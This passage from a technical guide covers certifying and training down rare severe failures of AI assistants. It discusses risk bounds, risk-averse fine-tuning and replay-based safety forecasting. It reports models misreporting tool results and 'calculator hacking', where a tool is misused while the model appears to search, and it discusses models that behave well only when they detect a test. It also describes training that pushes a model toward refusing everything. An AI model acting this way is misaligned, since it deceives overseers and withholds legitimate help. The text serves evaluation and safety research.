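They prove that no method can do better than this order on a family of problems where each candidate has its own rare action. A similar result holds when candidates share actions but differ enough from one another. The next table shows how A's bound changes in the running example, with everything else the same.

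| Change | A's bound per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|
| None | 3.65 |
| Ten loss limits instead of one | 4.12 |
| 1,000 candidates instead of five | 4.69 |
| Logging probability of 2.5% instead of 20% | 9.86 |

Comparing 1,000 candidates instead of five raises the bound much less than logging A rarely does, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates. But there are 5^1,000 policies that choose separately for each of 1,000 groups, and allowing for all of them raises the bound to 188 in 10,000, even for a policy with no logged severe failures. This bound correctly rules out the apparently perfect policy described at the start of this section.

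### Keeping track of which action failed

A summary of the log can be far less useful than the log itself. Suppose the system picks between two actions with equal probability, and the operator keeps only each candidate policy's weight for each record, set to zero if the loss exceeds the limit. If the candidates are "always take action 1" and "always take action 2", a good outcome produces the pair (2, 0) after action 1 and (0, 2) after action 2. A failure produces (0, 0) after either action. A log in which action 1 caused every failure could therefore have the same summary as one in which action 2 did.

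The operator could still compare the numbers of good outcomes, but those numbers barely differ when failures are rare. Bourigault and Bourigault prove that any method limited to these summaries needs on the order of (1 − u)/u times as many records, where u is the allowed failure rate. This ratio is 99 for an allowed rate of 1% and 1,999 for 0.05%. In their simulation with two actions and an allowed rate of 1%, an exact test needed 421,000 records with the summaries alone and 6,800 when it also had how often each action occurred.

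The empirical-Bernstein bound can be reconstructed using the two totals mentioned earlier, the sum of each candidate's weights and the sum of their squares. For A, these are 1,000,000 and 5,000,000. Records without a severe failure contribute 999,800 and 4,999,000, so subtracting them leaves totals of 200 and 1,000 for severe failures. Dividing 200 by a million gives the estimated rate of 0.02%, and the two severe-failure totals give the sample variance. In tests, the reconstructed bounds matched those from the full log almost exactly.

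The totals work only for candidates and loss limits that the operator chose before discarding the records. To evaluate a new candidate later, the operator needs the full log.

The 14-fold gap reported earlier for RouterBench at the 95% requirement depends on how the log was collected. It narrowed to 8,600 versus 13,700 records when the logging policy usually picked one cheap model and chose a model uniformly at random only 20% of the time.

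Bourigault and Bourigault also checked a certificate against new data. They ran seven configurations of open-weight language models on mathematics problems and used the number of tokens in each answer as the loss. They wanted at least 90% of answers to stay within 2,161 tokens. Using a log of 9,800 problems, a betting method of the kind described below certified one of 32 candidates, with an upper bound of 9.7% on the share of answers over the limit. On 2,000 new problems, 5.1% of that candidate's answers exceeded the limit. This is limited evidence about rare failures, because the allowed rate of 10% is 200 times the rate allowed in the running example.

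### Reusing the log without a correction

An operator might select the best candidate and then calculate an ordinary 95% bound for it as if it were the only candidate. If all five configurations were just over the limit and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 23% of the time.

In simulations by Bourigault and Bourigault with 32 unsafe candidates, a method that did not correct for the search over candidates or the tuning of the bound wrongly certified a candidate about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. Errors were more frequent on RouterBench when many routers were just over the limit. There, a method that lacked only the correction for the search wrongly certified a router in 26% of runs with 32 routers, 67% with 128 and 100% with 1,024. Methods that corrected for the search wrongly certified one in at most 0.8% of runs.

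Another valid approach is to select a candidate on one half of the log and certify it on the other. This is simple, but it needed 1.4 to 1.9 times as many records as one full-log method in the simulations and 6.6 to 11 times as many on RouterBench. With only half the records for selection, the operator often picked a router so close to the limit that they couldn't certify it on the other half.

### Collecting more data after an inconclusive result

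The empirical-Bernstein bound does not allow the operator to wait for more records and try again after B's inconclusive result, because its error rate applies to a single log size chosen in advance. Each new attempt is another chance to certify an unsafe policy by luck.

If the operator can plan the checks, one solution is to divide the permitted error among them. Ten planned checks raise A's bound at one million records from 3.65 to 4.12, just as ten loss limits do.

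The alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one for each log size, that all hold simultaneously with a stated probability. The operator can therefore check the bound after every record and stop at any time. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) develops such sequences for logged decisions. One use is gated deployment, where the operator switches to a new policy as soon as the bound shows it is better than the current one.

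Many of these methods work like a series of bets against the claim that a candidate is unsafe. Bourigault and Bourigault describe a version for exceedance rates. For A, the operator starts with a stake of 1 and chooses a bet size b between 0 and 0.5. Records from other configurations leave the stake unchanged. Each record from A multiplies it by

- 1 + 0.0005 × b if there is no severe failure
- 1 − 0.9995 × b if there is one

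If A's true rate is 5 in 10,000 or higher, the stake cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The operator can therefore certify A as soon as the stake reaches 100. If the operator applies the same rule to all five candidates, the probability of wrongly certifying any of them is at most 5%.

With b = 0.5, A's stake would typically reach 100 after about 207,000 records of the whole log. With b = 0.2, B's stake would take about 2.1 million records. B would probably never pass with b = 0.5, because each severe failure would halve the stake and the gains between failures would be too small to offset these losses. The operator can change b over time, but each bet may depend only on earlier records.

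Waudby-Smith and colleagues also allow the logging policy to change as it learns from earlier outcomes, and they don't require a known maximum weight. They give the example of a medical trial in which most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. A bound based on the maximum weight of 1,000 would be unnecessarily wide for a log in which most weights are 5.

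Their basic method can put an upper bound on harm without a maximum weight, but it does so by weighting the harmless outcomes. These records are abundant, and weighting them makes tail estimates imprecise. In the *Coverage Cliffs* simulation with two actions and an allowed rate of 1%, betting on harmless outcomes needed 922,000 records, while betting on failures needed 11,200. An operator who controls the logging probabilities knows the maximum weight and should bet on failures.

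### Choosing a policy or keeping the current one

A valid decision depends on the order in which the operator does things.

1. Use earlier data to develop the candidates and choose the loss limit, the allowed failure rate, the error rate and the method. Set the log size, or choose a method that can be checked at any time.
2. Calculate how often each candidate would take an action that the log doesn't cover. Either forbid those actions or add their share to the candidate's bound.
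3. Calculate the upper bound for every candidate, allowing for the full number of candidates, loss limits and planned checks.
4. Among the candidates that pass, choose the one with the best ordinary performance, such as the lowest mean loss.
5. If none passes, keep the current policy for the time being and record the result as inconclusive.

In the running example, A passes and B doesn't, so the operator cannot choose B even though its mean loss is lower. If B also passed in a larger log, the operator would choose B for its lower mean loss. An operator who would still prefer A has set the allowed rate too high.

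Keeping the current policy by default doesn't show that it is safe. The operator should test it against the same limit, which is easier than testing a candidate because every record has weight 1. If the lower bound on the current policy's failure rate is above the allowed rate, the operator should reduce the risk in a way that needs no statistical comparison, such as turning off a dangerous tool.

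A certified candidate can also be worse than the current policy. If the current policy fails severely once in 10,000 requests, A meets the limit of 5 but would double the number of severe failures. An operator who wants an improvement can set the allowed rate at or below the current policy's rate, measured on earlier data, or calculate a bound on the difference between the two policies' severe failure rates.

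### Assumptions that a certificate does not test

The bound covers random variation in the log, but not mistakes in the logging probabilities, the labels or the assumption that future requests will resemble past ones. The table shows how far A's bound would move if some of these were wrong.

| What is wrong | A's bound per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 |
| The true logging probability was 0.18, not 0.2 | 4.05 |
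| The log omits 1 in 10,000 of the candidate's actions | 4.65 |
| Severe failures become 40% more common after deployment | 5.11 |
| The 40 failures came from eight incidents of five each | About 7.4 |

The last row matters because the bound assumes independent records. If one faulty tool causes several failures, they provide less evidence than the same number of separate failures. An operator who expects such incidents should treat a whole incident or day as one record.

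When the operator has to estimate the logging probabilities, Bourigault and Bourigault require a separate dataset for the estimate and a guaranteed limit on its error. The operator then increases the weights to allow for that error and reserves part of the permitted error rate in case the limit doesn't hold. There is no guarantee if the operator fits the probabilities to the certification log and treats them as exact.

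A grader that misses severe failures makes every bound too low, and a larger log does not correct this. The certificate applies to single decisions pooled across all traffic, so it does not bound failures within a particular group of users or harm that builds up over several turns.

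## Training a model to avoid its worst outcomes

If no logged configuration meets the operator's limit, the operator may have to change the model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average loss, which can fall while severe failures become more common, as the comparison of A and B shows. Risk-averse fine-tuning trains the model to lower a tail measure instead.

During training, the model writes new responses to a set of prompts, often taken from a log, and a scorer, usually another model trained on human judgements, assigns each response a loss. Because these methods score the model's own responses instead of reweighting logged ones, they avoid the overlap problem. But they depend on the scorer being right about responses that no user has received.

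### Deriving the CVaR gradient

To reduce CVaR, we need its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases it fastest. We can start from the minimisation formula:

CVaR = min over c of { c + (1/u) × E[max(loss − c, 0)] }

The minimum is at c = value-at-risk. Changing the parameters also moves this threshold, but near a minimum a small change in c has almost no effect on the expression, so we can treat c as fixed. The parameters then matter only through the probability of each response. Since ∇π(a | x) = π(a | x) × ∇log π(a | x), we get

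∇CVaR = (1/u) × E[∇log π(a | x) × max(loss − value-at-risk, 0)]

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which makes responses with losses above the value-at-risk less likely and pushes harder against those with larger losses.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the equivalent formula for rewards with a continuous distribution. They warn against applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst samples alone. In ordinary training we can subtract any constant from the loss, because ∇log π averages to zero over all responses. It doesn't average to zero over the worst ones, so the constant affects the gradient, and only subtracting the value-at-risk gives the correct one. With any other constant, the error can be arbitrarily large.

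For A at u = 1%, the value-at-risk is 1, so minor failures contribute nothing to the gradient. Each severe failure contributes (100 − 1)/0.01 = 9,900 times its ∇log π. The factor of 9,900 matches the one in the earlier formula for A's CVaR, 1 + 9,900 × the severe failure rate.

### Why most batches teach the model nothing

Training estimates the gradient from batches of responses. At u = 1%, only about five responses in a batch of 512 fall in the tail, and the method discards the rest. The threshold is also uncertain because it comes from the fifth or sixth worst response.

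The problem is worse in the running example, where a batch of 512 responses from A contains 0.1 severe failures on average and about 90% of batches contain none. In a batch with no severe failures, the five worst responses are all minor failures with a loss of 1. This loss equals the estimated value-at-risk, so the estimated gradient is zero.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows that training can get almost no signal when many of the worst outcomes are tied. If a quarter of episodes share the worst possible result, u is 5% and each batch has 400 episodes, the paper's bound puts the chance of any usable signal in a million updates below one in ten million. Yes/no harm labels create the same problem. If the harm rate is 2% and u is 1%, every response in the tail has a loss of 1 and the gradient vanishes. Once the harm rate falls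 below 1%, the CVaR gradient is 100 times the gradient of the harm rate, so CVaR adds nothing to ordinary training against harm.

Training only on the worst episodes can also hide good behaviour from the agent. In one of Greenberg and colleagues' tests, an agent could take a short route through a zone where a guard sometimes demanded a large payment, or a longer route around it. In the worst 5% of episodes, the agent either met the guard or never reached the goal. The longer, safer route never appeared in those episodes, so an agent trained with standard CVaR never learned to take it.

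Their remedy is to begin training with the whole batch, gradually narrow to the worst fraction u, and sample risky conditions more often. For an assistant, the extra sampling could mean choosing more prompts like those that led to logged failures. In the earlier example, all of A's severe failures were in a language with 1% of traffic. If half the training prompts were in that language, a batch of 512 would contain about five severe failures instead of 0.1. Each response to those prompts would then need a weight of 1/50 to keep the gradient correct for ordinary traffic.

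Another approach is to learn from every episode. CVaR at tail fraction u is the average of the quantiles (values-at-risk) at all tail fractions from 0 to u. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a term for these quantiles to the training objective. A network trained on both good and bad episodes predicts the distribution of future rewards from each point in an episode. The paper tests the method on a maze, a lunar lander and an inverted pendulum, with 20 episodes per update and tail fractions of 10% or 20%. In the maze, plain CVaR training failed, while the new method quickly settled on the safe route.

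It is still unknown whether the quantile part converges from any starting point. Luo and Delage did not test language models, and bad outcomes were common in their tasks because risky areas added random rewards on every visit. Learning from every episode makes better use of the bad outcomes that occur, but it can't provide examples of those that never occurred. The method probably suits an assistant that takes many steps with tools better than one that writes a single reply, because a single reply has no intermediate rewards.

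### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a language model to score well on a model of human preferences, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model. Training uses every response at first, then gradually drops the best ones until only the worst fraction u remains. The method subtracts a learned baseline instead of the value-at-risk, so it only approximates the CVaR gradient.

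The researchers trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews positively and to continue online comments without toxicity. On the most negative review prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. Risk-averse training also reduced toxicity more than ordinary RLHF did. However, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a fixed sample of good text, rose slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, showed the same pattern in a single run.

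These results do not show that rare failures became less frequent. The reported tail consists of the worst prompts, and the score is an average over the responses to them. A model could do well on that average and still occasionally give a terrible response to an ordinary prompt.

The tail fractions compared were also large, at 20% to 40%. In the running example, CVaR favours B even when the tail is only the worst 10%, so training on a larger tail could move a model from A's behaviour towards B's, which has twice as many severe failures.

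### One model for several risk levels

Chaudhary and colleagues' method needs a separate training run for each tail fraction. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes the tail fraction u as an input, so an operator can choose a more cautious setting for medical questions than for creative writing.

A small network predicts the threshold c for each prompt and tail fraction u. During training, each response above the threshold raises it, and each response below lowers it. The increase is 1/u − 1 times as large as the decrease, which makes it nine times as large at u = 10% and the same size at u = 50%. The threshold therefore settles where a fraction u of responses lie above it. The language model has five extra sets of attention parameters, and another small network mixes them according to u. This added about 1% to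 the size of the main test model, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters).

They trained it at tail fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at levels in between. The table shows the average harm score in each tail on a safety dataset, with the signs reversed so that lower is safer.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.83 | 2.66 | 2.60 | 2.38 |
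| Risk-averse RLHF at 90% only | −5.57 | −6.62 | −7.55 | −8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at 10% only | −8.48 | −8.68 | −9.06 | −9.14 |
| Separate risk-averse model for each level | −8.58 | −8.73 | −9.10 | −9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | −8.54 | −8.71 | −9.08 | −9.19 |

The single model nearly matches models trained separately for each level. The model trained only at 10% does too, which suggests that adjustable caution adds little on this dataset. Adjustable caution helps more on film reviews, where the model trained at 10% does noticeably worse at the 80% level.

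Liu and colleagues also used a different language model to judge the safety of the responses. On the same dataset, it preferred the separately trained models' responses in 52% to 56% of comparisons, so the close match does not depend entirely on the scorer used in training. They did not train at 1%, and they leave open how an operator should choose u.

Their objective computes CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, which can hide failures concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts always cause a severe failure and the others never fail. CVaR at the worst 1% is then 100 when pooled over all traffic, but the average of the per-prompt values is 1.

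### Dominance constraints with weights on the tail

The dominance constraint of Chittepu and colleagues, described earlier, counts only the quantiles where the new model is less harmful than the reference, so B could pass with A as the reference. Their weighted version can largely prevent this.

Weighting all quantiles equally gives the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst fraction u gives CVaR. Both are spectral risk measures, and the rest of that family comes from other weights that increase towards the worst outcomes. With all the weight on the worst 1%, B shows no improvement over A at any quantile that counts, so it fails to meet any positive minimum improvement.

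The guarantee is still conditional because the reduction in a spectral risk measure equals the weighted improvements minus the weighted deteriorations, and the constraint sets a minimum only for the improvements. A model could therefore satisfy the constraint while getting worse at some quantiles within the tail. Chittepu and colleagues say the deteriorations typically approach zero as training converges, but the constraint does not enforce this.

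They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, and compared it with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the mean harm score.

| Training method | Responses scored as safe |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% |
| Dominance, CVaR weights | 97% |

With CVaR weights, unsafe responses fell from 7% to 3%, but the average harm score was worse than under Safe RLHF and the responses were less helpful. The model that scored these responses was also used in training. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. The rates varied by about seven percentage points between training runs, so that difference is not convincing. A version with weights that rise smoothly towards the tail did better, and was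 judged less harmful in 30.4% of comparisons and more harmful in 20.7%.

### Sampling bad responses on purpose

As training succeeds, bad responses become rarer, and the model gets fewer chances to learn from those that remain. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this by training a second model to produce bad responses. Their method, RePULSe, repeats three steps:

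1. The main model writes responses, and ordinary reinforcement learning raises its average reward.
2. The second model learns to write responses that are both harmful and reasonably likely under the main model.
3. Training lowers the main model's probability of writing those responses.

The ideal distribution for the second model is the main model's probability of each response times exp(θ × loss), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the worst-case distribution from the dual of entropic risk. The gradient of the entropic risk is (1/θ) times the average of ∇log π under this distribution, so the third step amounts to reducing the entropic risk of the responses to each prompt.

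The second model only approximates the ideal distribution, so RePULSe corrects its samples with importance weights for whole replies. These weights have the length problem described earlier, though the probabilities are easy to calculate because both models are available. The experiments used replies of at most 100 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of a bad response. A small version of GPT-2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with up to two tokens, and they counted any response containing a listed offensive word as bad. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with nearly the same average reward.

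They then trained models with 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Every method got the same total number of samples, so RePULSe, which needs about twice as many per update, made half as many updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward and bad responses, particularly where bad responses were already rare. It also appeared to resist automated attacks better, although that test used only ten prompts.

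If the second model produced a severe failure in one response out of ten, a batch of 512 would contain about 51 examples on average instead of 0.1. Training it to fail that often may be hard, because a main model that seldom fails provides few examples to start from. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and expect RePULSe to do worse when the main model is still improving quickly and would benefit more from extra updates. Because the second model is trained to produce harmful responses, an operator has to protect it from theft or misuse.

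### When training can control the tail

Better sampling does not help if the model has no good alternative to its failures. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studied this problem with simulated robots. It gave each episode a safety budget of 25 and called a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes was within that budget.

Five standard safety methods all failed on navigation tasks, with tail costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. One policy met the budget on average, with a mean cost of 19, but its tail cost was 139. Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint. On the main navigation task, the return (the reward for doing the task) fell towards zero as they tightened the constraints, but the tail cost stayed above about 130.

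The results were much better on locomotion tasks, where the robot had to move without exceeding a speed limit. A tail-aware method was safe in every training run on three of the four tasks while performing well. Simpler methods, including an ordinary constraint on the mean with a lower limit, also worked in some cases.

The difference seems to depend on how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and successful. On two locomotion tasks, at least 99.5% of episodes were safe, and their returns were high. On one navigation task, only 7% of episodes were safe and had high returns. This is a correlation across eight tasks, and all the successes were on locomotion tasks. In another test, with one training run per setting, adding hazards to a navigation task generally raised the tail cost, but the policy was not tail-safe even with a single hazard.

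The figures themselves do not apply to assistants. The simulator measured costs directly, and each tail estimate came from the worst ten of 100 episodes, far too few to study failures as rare as A's. An assistant can also refuse, ask a question or hand the request to a person, so it often has a low-risk option that still gives the user something.

Before training, the operator can sample many responses to prompts that have caused failures and count how many are both safe and useful. In the language where A fails, 98% of responses avoid severe failure. If most of those are useful, training mainly has to make existing good responses more likely, but if nearly all are refusals, training will probably produce more refusals.

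### Over-refusal, scorer errors and missing prompts

Minimizing CVaR alone can favor a model that refuses everything. Suppose each refusal is a minor failure with a loss of 1. A model that refuses every request then has a lower CVaR at the worst 1% than A (1 compared with 2.98), even though its mean loss is higher (1 compared with 0.07). Adding the mean loss to the objective helps only if CVaR has a low enough weight. With mean loss + λ × CVaR, refusing everything still scores better than A when λ is above about 0.47. Over-refusal shows up as more refusals and vaguer answers on harmless requests, especially those that resemble dangerous ones. Tests with only harmful requests will miss it because refusing those requests is usually correct.

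Scorer errors can also cause over-refusal. With the grader from the earlier example, about 85% of the responses flagged as severe failures are harmless. If training assigned a loss of 100 to every flagged response, it would mostly push the model away from acceptable answers.

The opposite error leaves harmful responses unpunished, and training can make them more likely. The usual sign is that training scores rise steadily while ratings from human reviewers or an independent judge improve little or not at all. Strange text is another sign. In one example from Chaudhary and colleagues, a review began by calling a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continued that the acting "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment score rose from −2.99 to 0.69, but the review no longer made sense. A second judge is less useful if it misses the same problems as the first, which may happen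 if both learned from similar data.

Training also cannot correct failures that its prompts never trigger. If the prompts left out the language in which A fails, A would have no severe failures during training, and its CVaR at the worst 1% would appear to be 1. RePULSe does not solve this, because it searches for bad responses to the prompts it has, not for new prompts. Testing on held-out prompts from the same collection would also miss the failures. Signs of the problem are failures that cluster in languages, topics or tools that were rare in the training set, or results that are much worse on later traffic than on traffic from the period that supplied the prompts.

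## Testing a candidate on logged conversations

Reweighting old replies rarely works for a newly trained model, so the operator needs replay.

### How replay works

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
2. Remove everything that followed, and have the candidate write the next reply with the system prompt, tools and settings it would have in service.
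3. Grade the loss of each reply.
4. Count how many losses exceed the limit t.

For n replies, the estimated exceedance probability is

Ĝ(t) = (1/n) × Σ 1{ℓᵢ > t}

With fresh responses, every weight in the earlier exceedance estimate equals 1, so long replies cause no problem. That is why fresh responses ranked policies far more accurately than reweighted logged responses in *Causal Judge Evaluation*.

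In exchange, a grader's judgement replaces the real outcome. The candidate also takes over a conversation that the old assistant started, so replay doesn't show how the candidate's own earlier answers would have changed what the user asked.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared replay forecasts with what happened after release. The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all since superseded. The conversations came only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

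A grader model checked replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The researchers ran the same checks on real traffic after each release. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal a failure that the grader misses in both sets of replies.

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before. That test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so three model changes give 27 comparisons.

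| Actual change in the failure rate | Direction right, replay | Direction right, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The difficult prompts gave wrong predictions for six large changes, three of them in extremist content. Every model scored zero for extremist content on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Replay's one error was predicting that sexual content would become less common with GPT-5.2, when it became more common.

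Replay did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumes that each failure will be as common under the new model as under the previous one. Williams and colleagues scored the GPT-5.4 forecasts by how unlikely they made the observed counts. If a forecast is p and K of N replies fail, the penalty is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Replay had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so it showed no overall gain. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. An operator can't use this pattern to decide when to trust replay, because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

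The penalty also depends mostly on common failures. Replay's poor forecast for fabricated facts raised its penalty about 70 times as much as its better forecast for extremist content lowered it. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had the lower average penalty. An operator worried about rare severe failures would weight these categories very differently.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the method afterwards and committed to new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes in the baseline figures, and correcting them made replay look worse. Replay still beat the difficult prompts on average (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

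### How far off the rates were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, though some errors were much larger. The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
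| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search for something. Replay predicted that it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate.

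The large errors were all underestimates, which are the dangerous kind. Nine of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of 1.5, and none was too high by more than about that factor.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release. Because these prompts came from real use of the model, any remaining difference from the real failure rate came from the test environment, such as different sampling software or a tool that behaved differently. They measured the effect of the prompts separately by comparing replays of GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was a sampling system unlike the one that served users, which they have since fixed.

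An operator can run part of this check before testing a new model, by replaying the current assistant on its own logged conversations and comparing the failure rate in the replay with the one in the log. If the rates differ widely, the environment needs repair. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because a new model may use a tool in a way that exposes a fault the current model never triggers.

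The choice of conversations also matters. Failure rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts during each deployment complicate that comparison. This variation is a reason to use the most recent traffic available.

Models are also less likely to recognise replay as a test than tests that people write by hand. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every traditional test they tried. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be harder to catch with traditional tests.

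### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent's next action depends on what its last one returned. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' decisions, describes two kinds of replay to handle this. A "mock" replay gives the new model the tool results from the original run, and a "live" replay carries out the original plan again on real systems.

Using recorded results is safe, but they cover only the calls the old agent made. If the candidate deletes a folder that the old agent merely listed, the log contains no result for the deletion. Letting the candidate act on live systems would produce one, but it could cause the harm the operator is trying to predict.

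Williams and colleagues instead had a language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that identical calls get identical results
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands safely
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

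They then showed another model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, this judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all four kinds of help, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this same kind of judge, so a different judge might find differences that this one missed. In a more direct check, they replayed GPT-5.4 with simulated tools and found misbehaviour rates similar to those in its real sessions.

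An operator can also train a simulator on logged runs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes one called ADWM. The agent chooses an action, the simulator predicts the observation the environment would return, and the agent reads it and acts again. A separate part predicts the reward at each step. ADWM generates each observation as a whole by refining random noise, so one wrong word early on doesn't spoil the rest. Errors can still build up from step to step.

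The tests covered question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. The method's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with real performance, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Ordinary importance weighting averaged −0.61 because the probability ratios for whole runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

The ranking task was fairly easy because the policies differed greatly in quality. The researchers made most of them by replacing anywhere from none to all of an agent's actions with random ones. Five of the six comparisons had only five policies each, and one 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. The researchers also measured only ranks, so a predicted failure rate could be far off even when the order is right. When policies are close in quality, Liu and colleagues suggest running a few live tests.

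Neither kind of simulator reliably predicts consequences that are missing from its evidence. If no logged agent overwrote a backup, the simulator has to predict the result without an example, and it may predict no harm.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to an operator's log, so Williams and colleagues repeated their tests with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of cases, somewhat better than guessing.

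Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied five models and found that the method's errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample contained few situations in which those failures could occur. WildChat may help an outsider compare ordinary chat behaviour, but it's a poor substitute for an operator's own log when testing an agent.

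### What it means to find no failures

Suppose that n independent replies contain no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the limit 3/n comes from −log 0.05, about 2.996. With no failures in 6,000 replies, the limit is 5 in 10,000, and with none in a million it is 3 in a million. An operator who tests five candidates and wants all five limits to hold at once needs a limit of about 4.6/n for each.

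The limit assumes a grader that catches every failure. If the grader catches 90% of them, the limit rises to about 3.3/n.

The 3/n limit also assumes that each reply answers a separately sampled request. Suppose a candidate always fails on one request in 5,000 and never on the others. If an operator samples 1,000 requests and generates 100 replies to each, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains none of the requests that cause the failure. The operator would then see no failures in 100,000 replies, and 3/n would give a limit of 3 in 100,000, although the true rate is 20 in 100,000. To estimate the failure rate across all traffic, the operator should generate one reply to each of many requests.

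Finding a new kind of failure takes more data than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automatic search would detect any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds and a 5% error rate, they calculated that about 700,000 conversations would be enough to find those with a rate above roughly 3 in 100,000, which is nearly seven times the limit from 3/n. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. A retrospective test showed that it would have found calculator hacking in replays of GPT-5.1 before that model's release, but this is a single example of a fairly common failure.

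A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, you would need to replay 30 million. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Sampling rare failures on purpose

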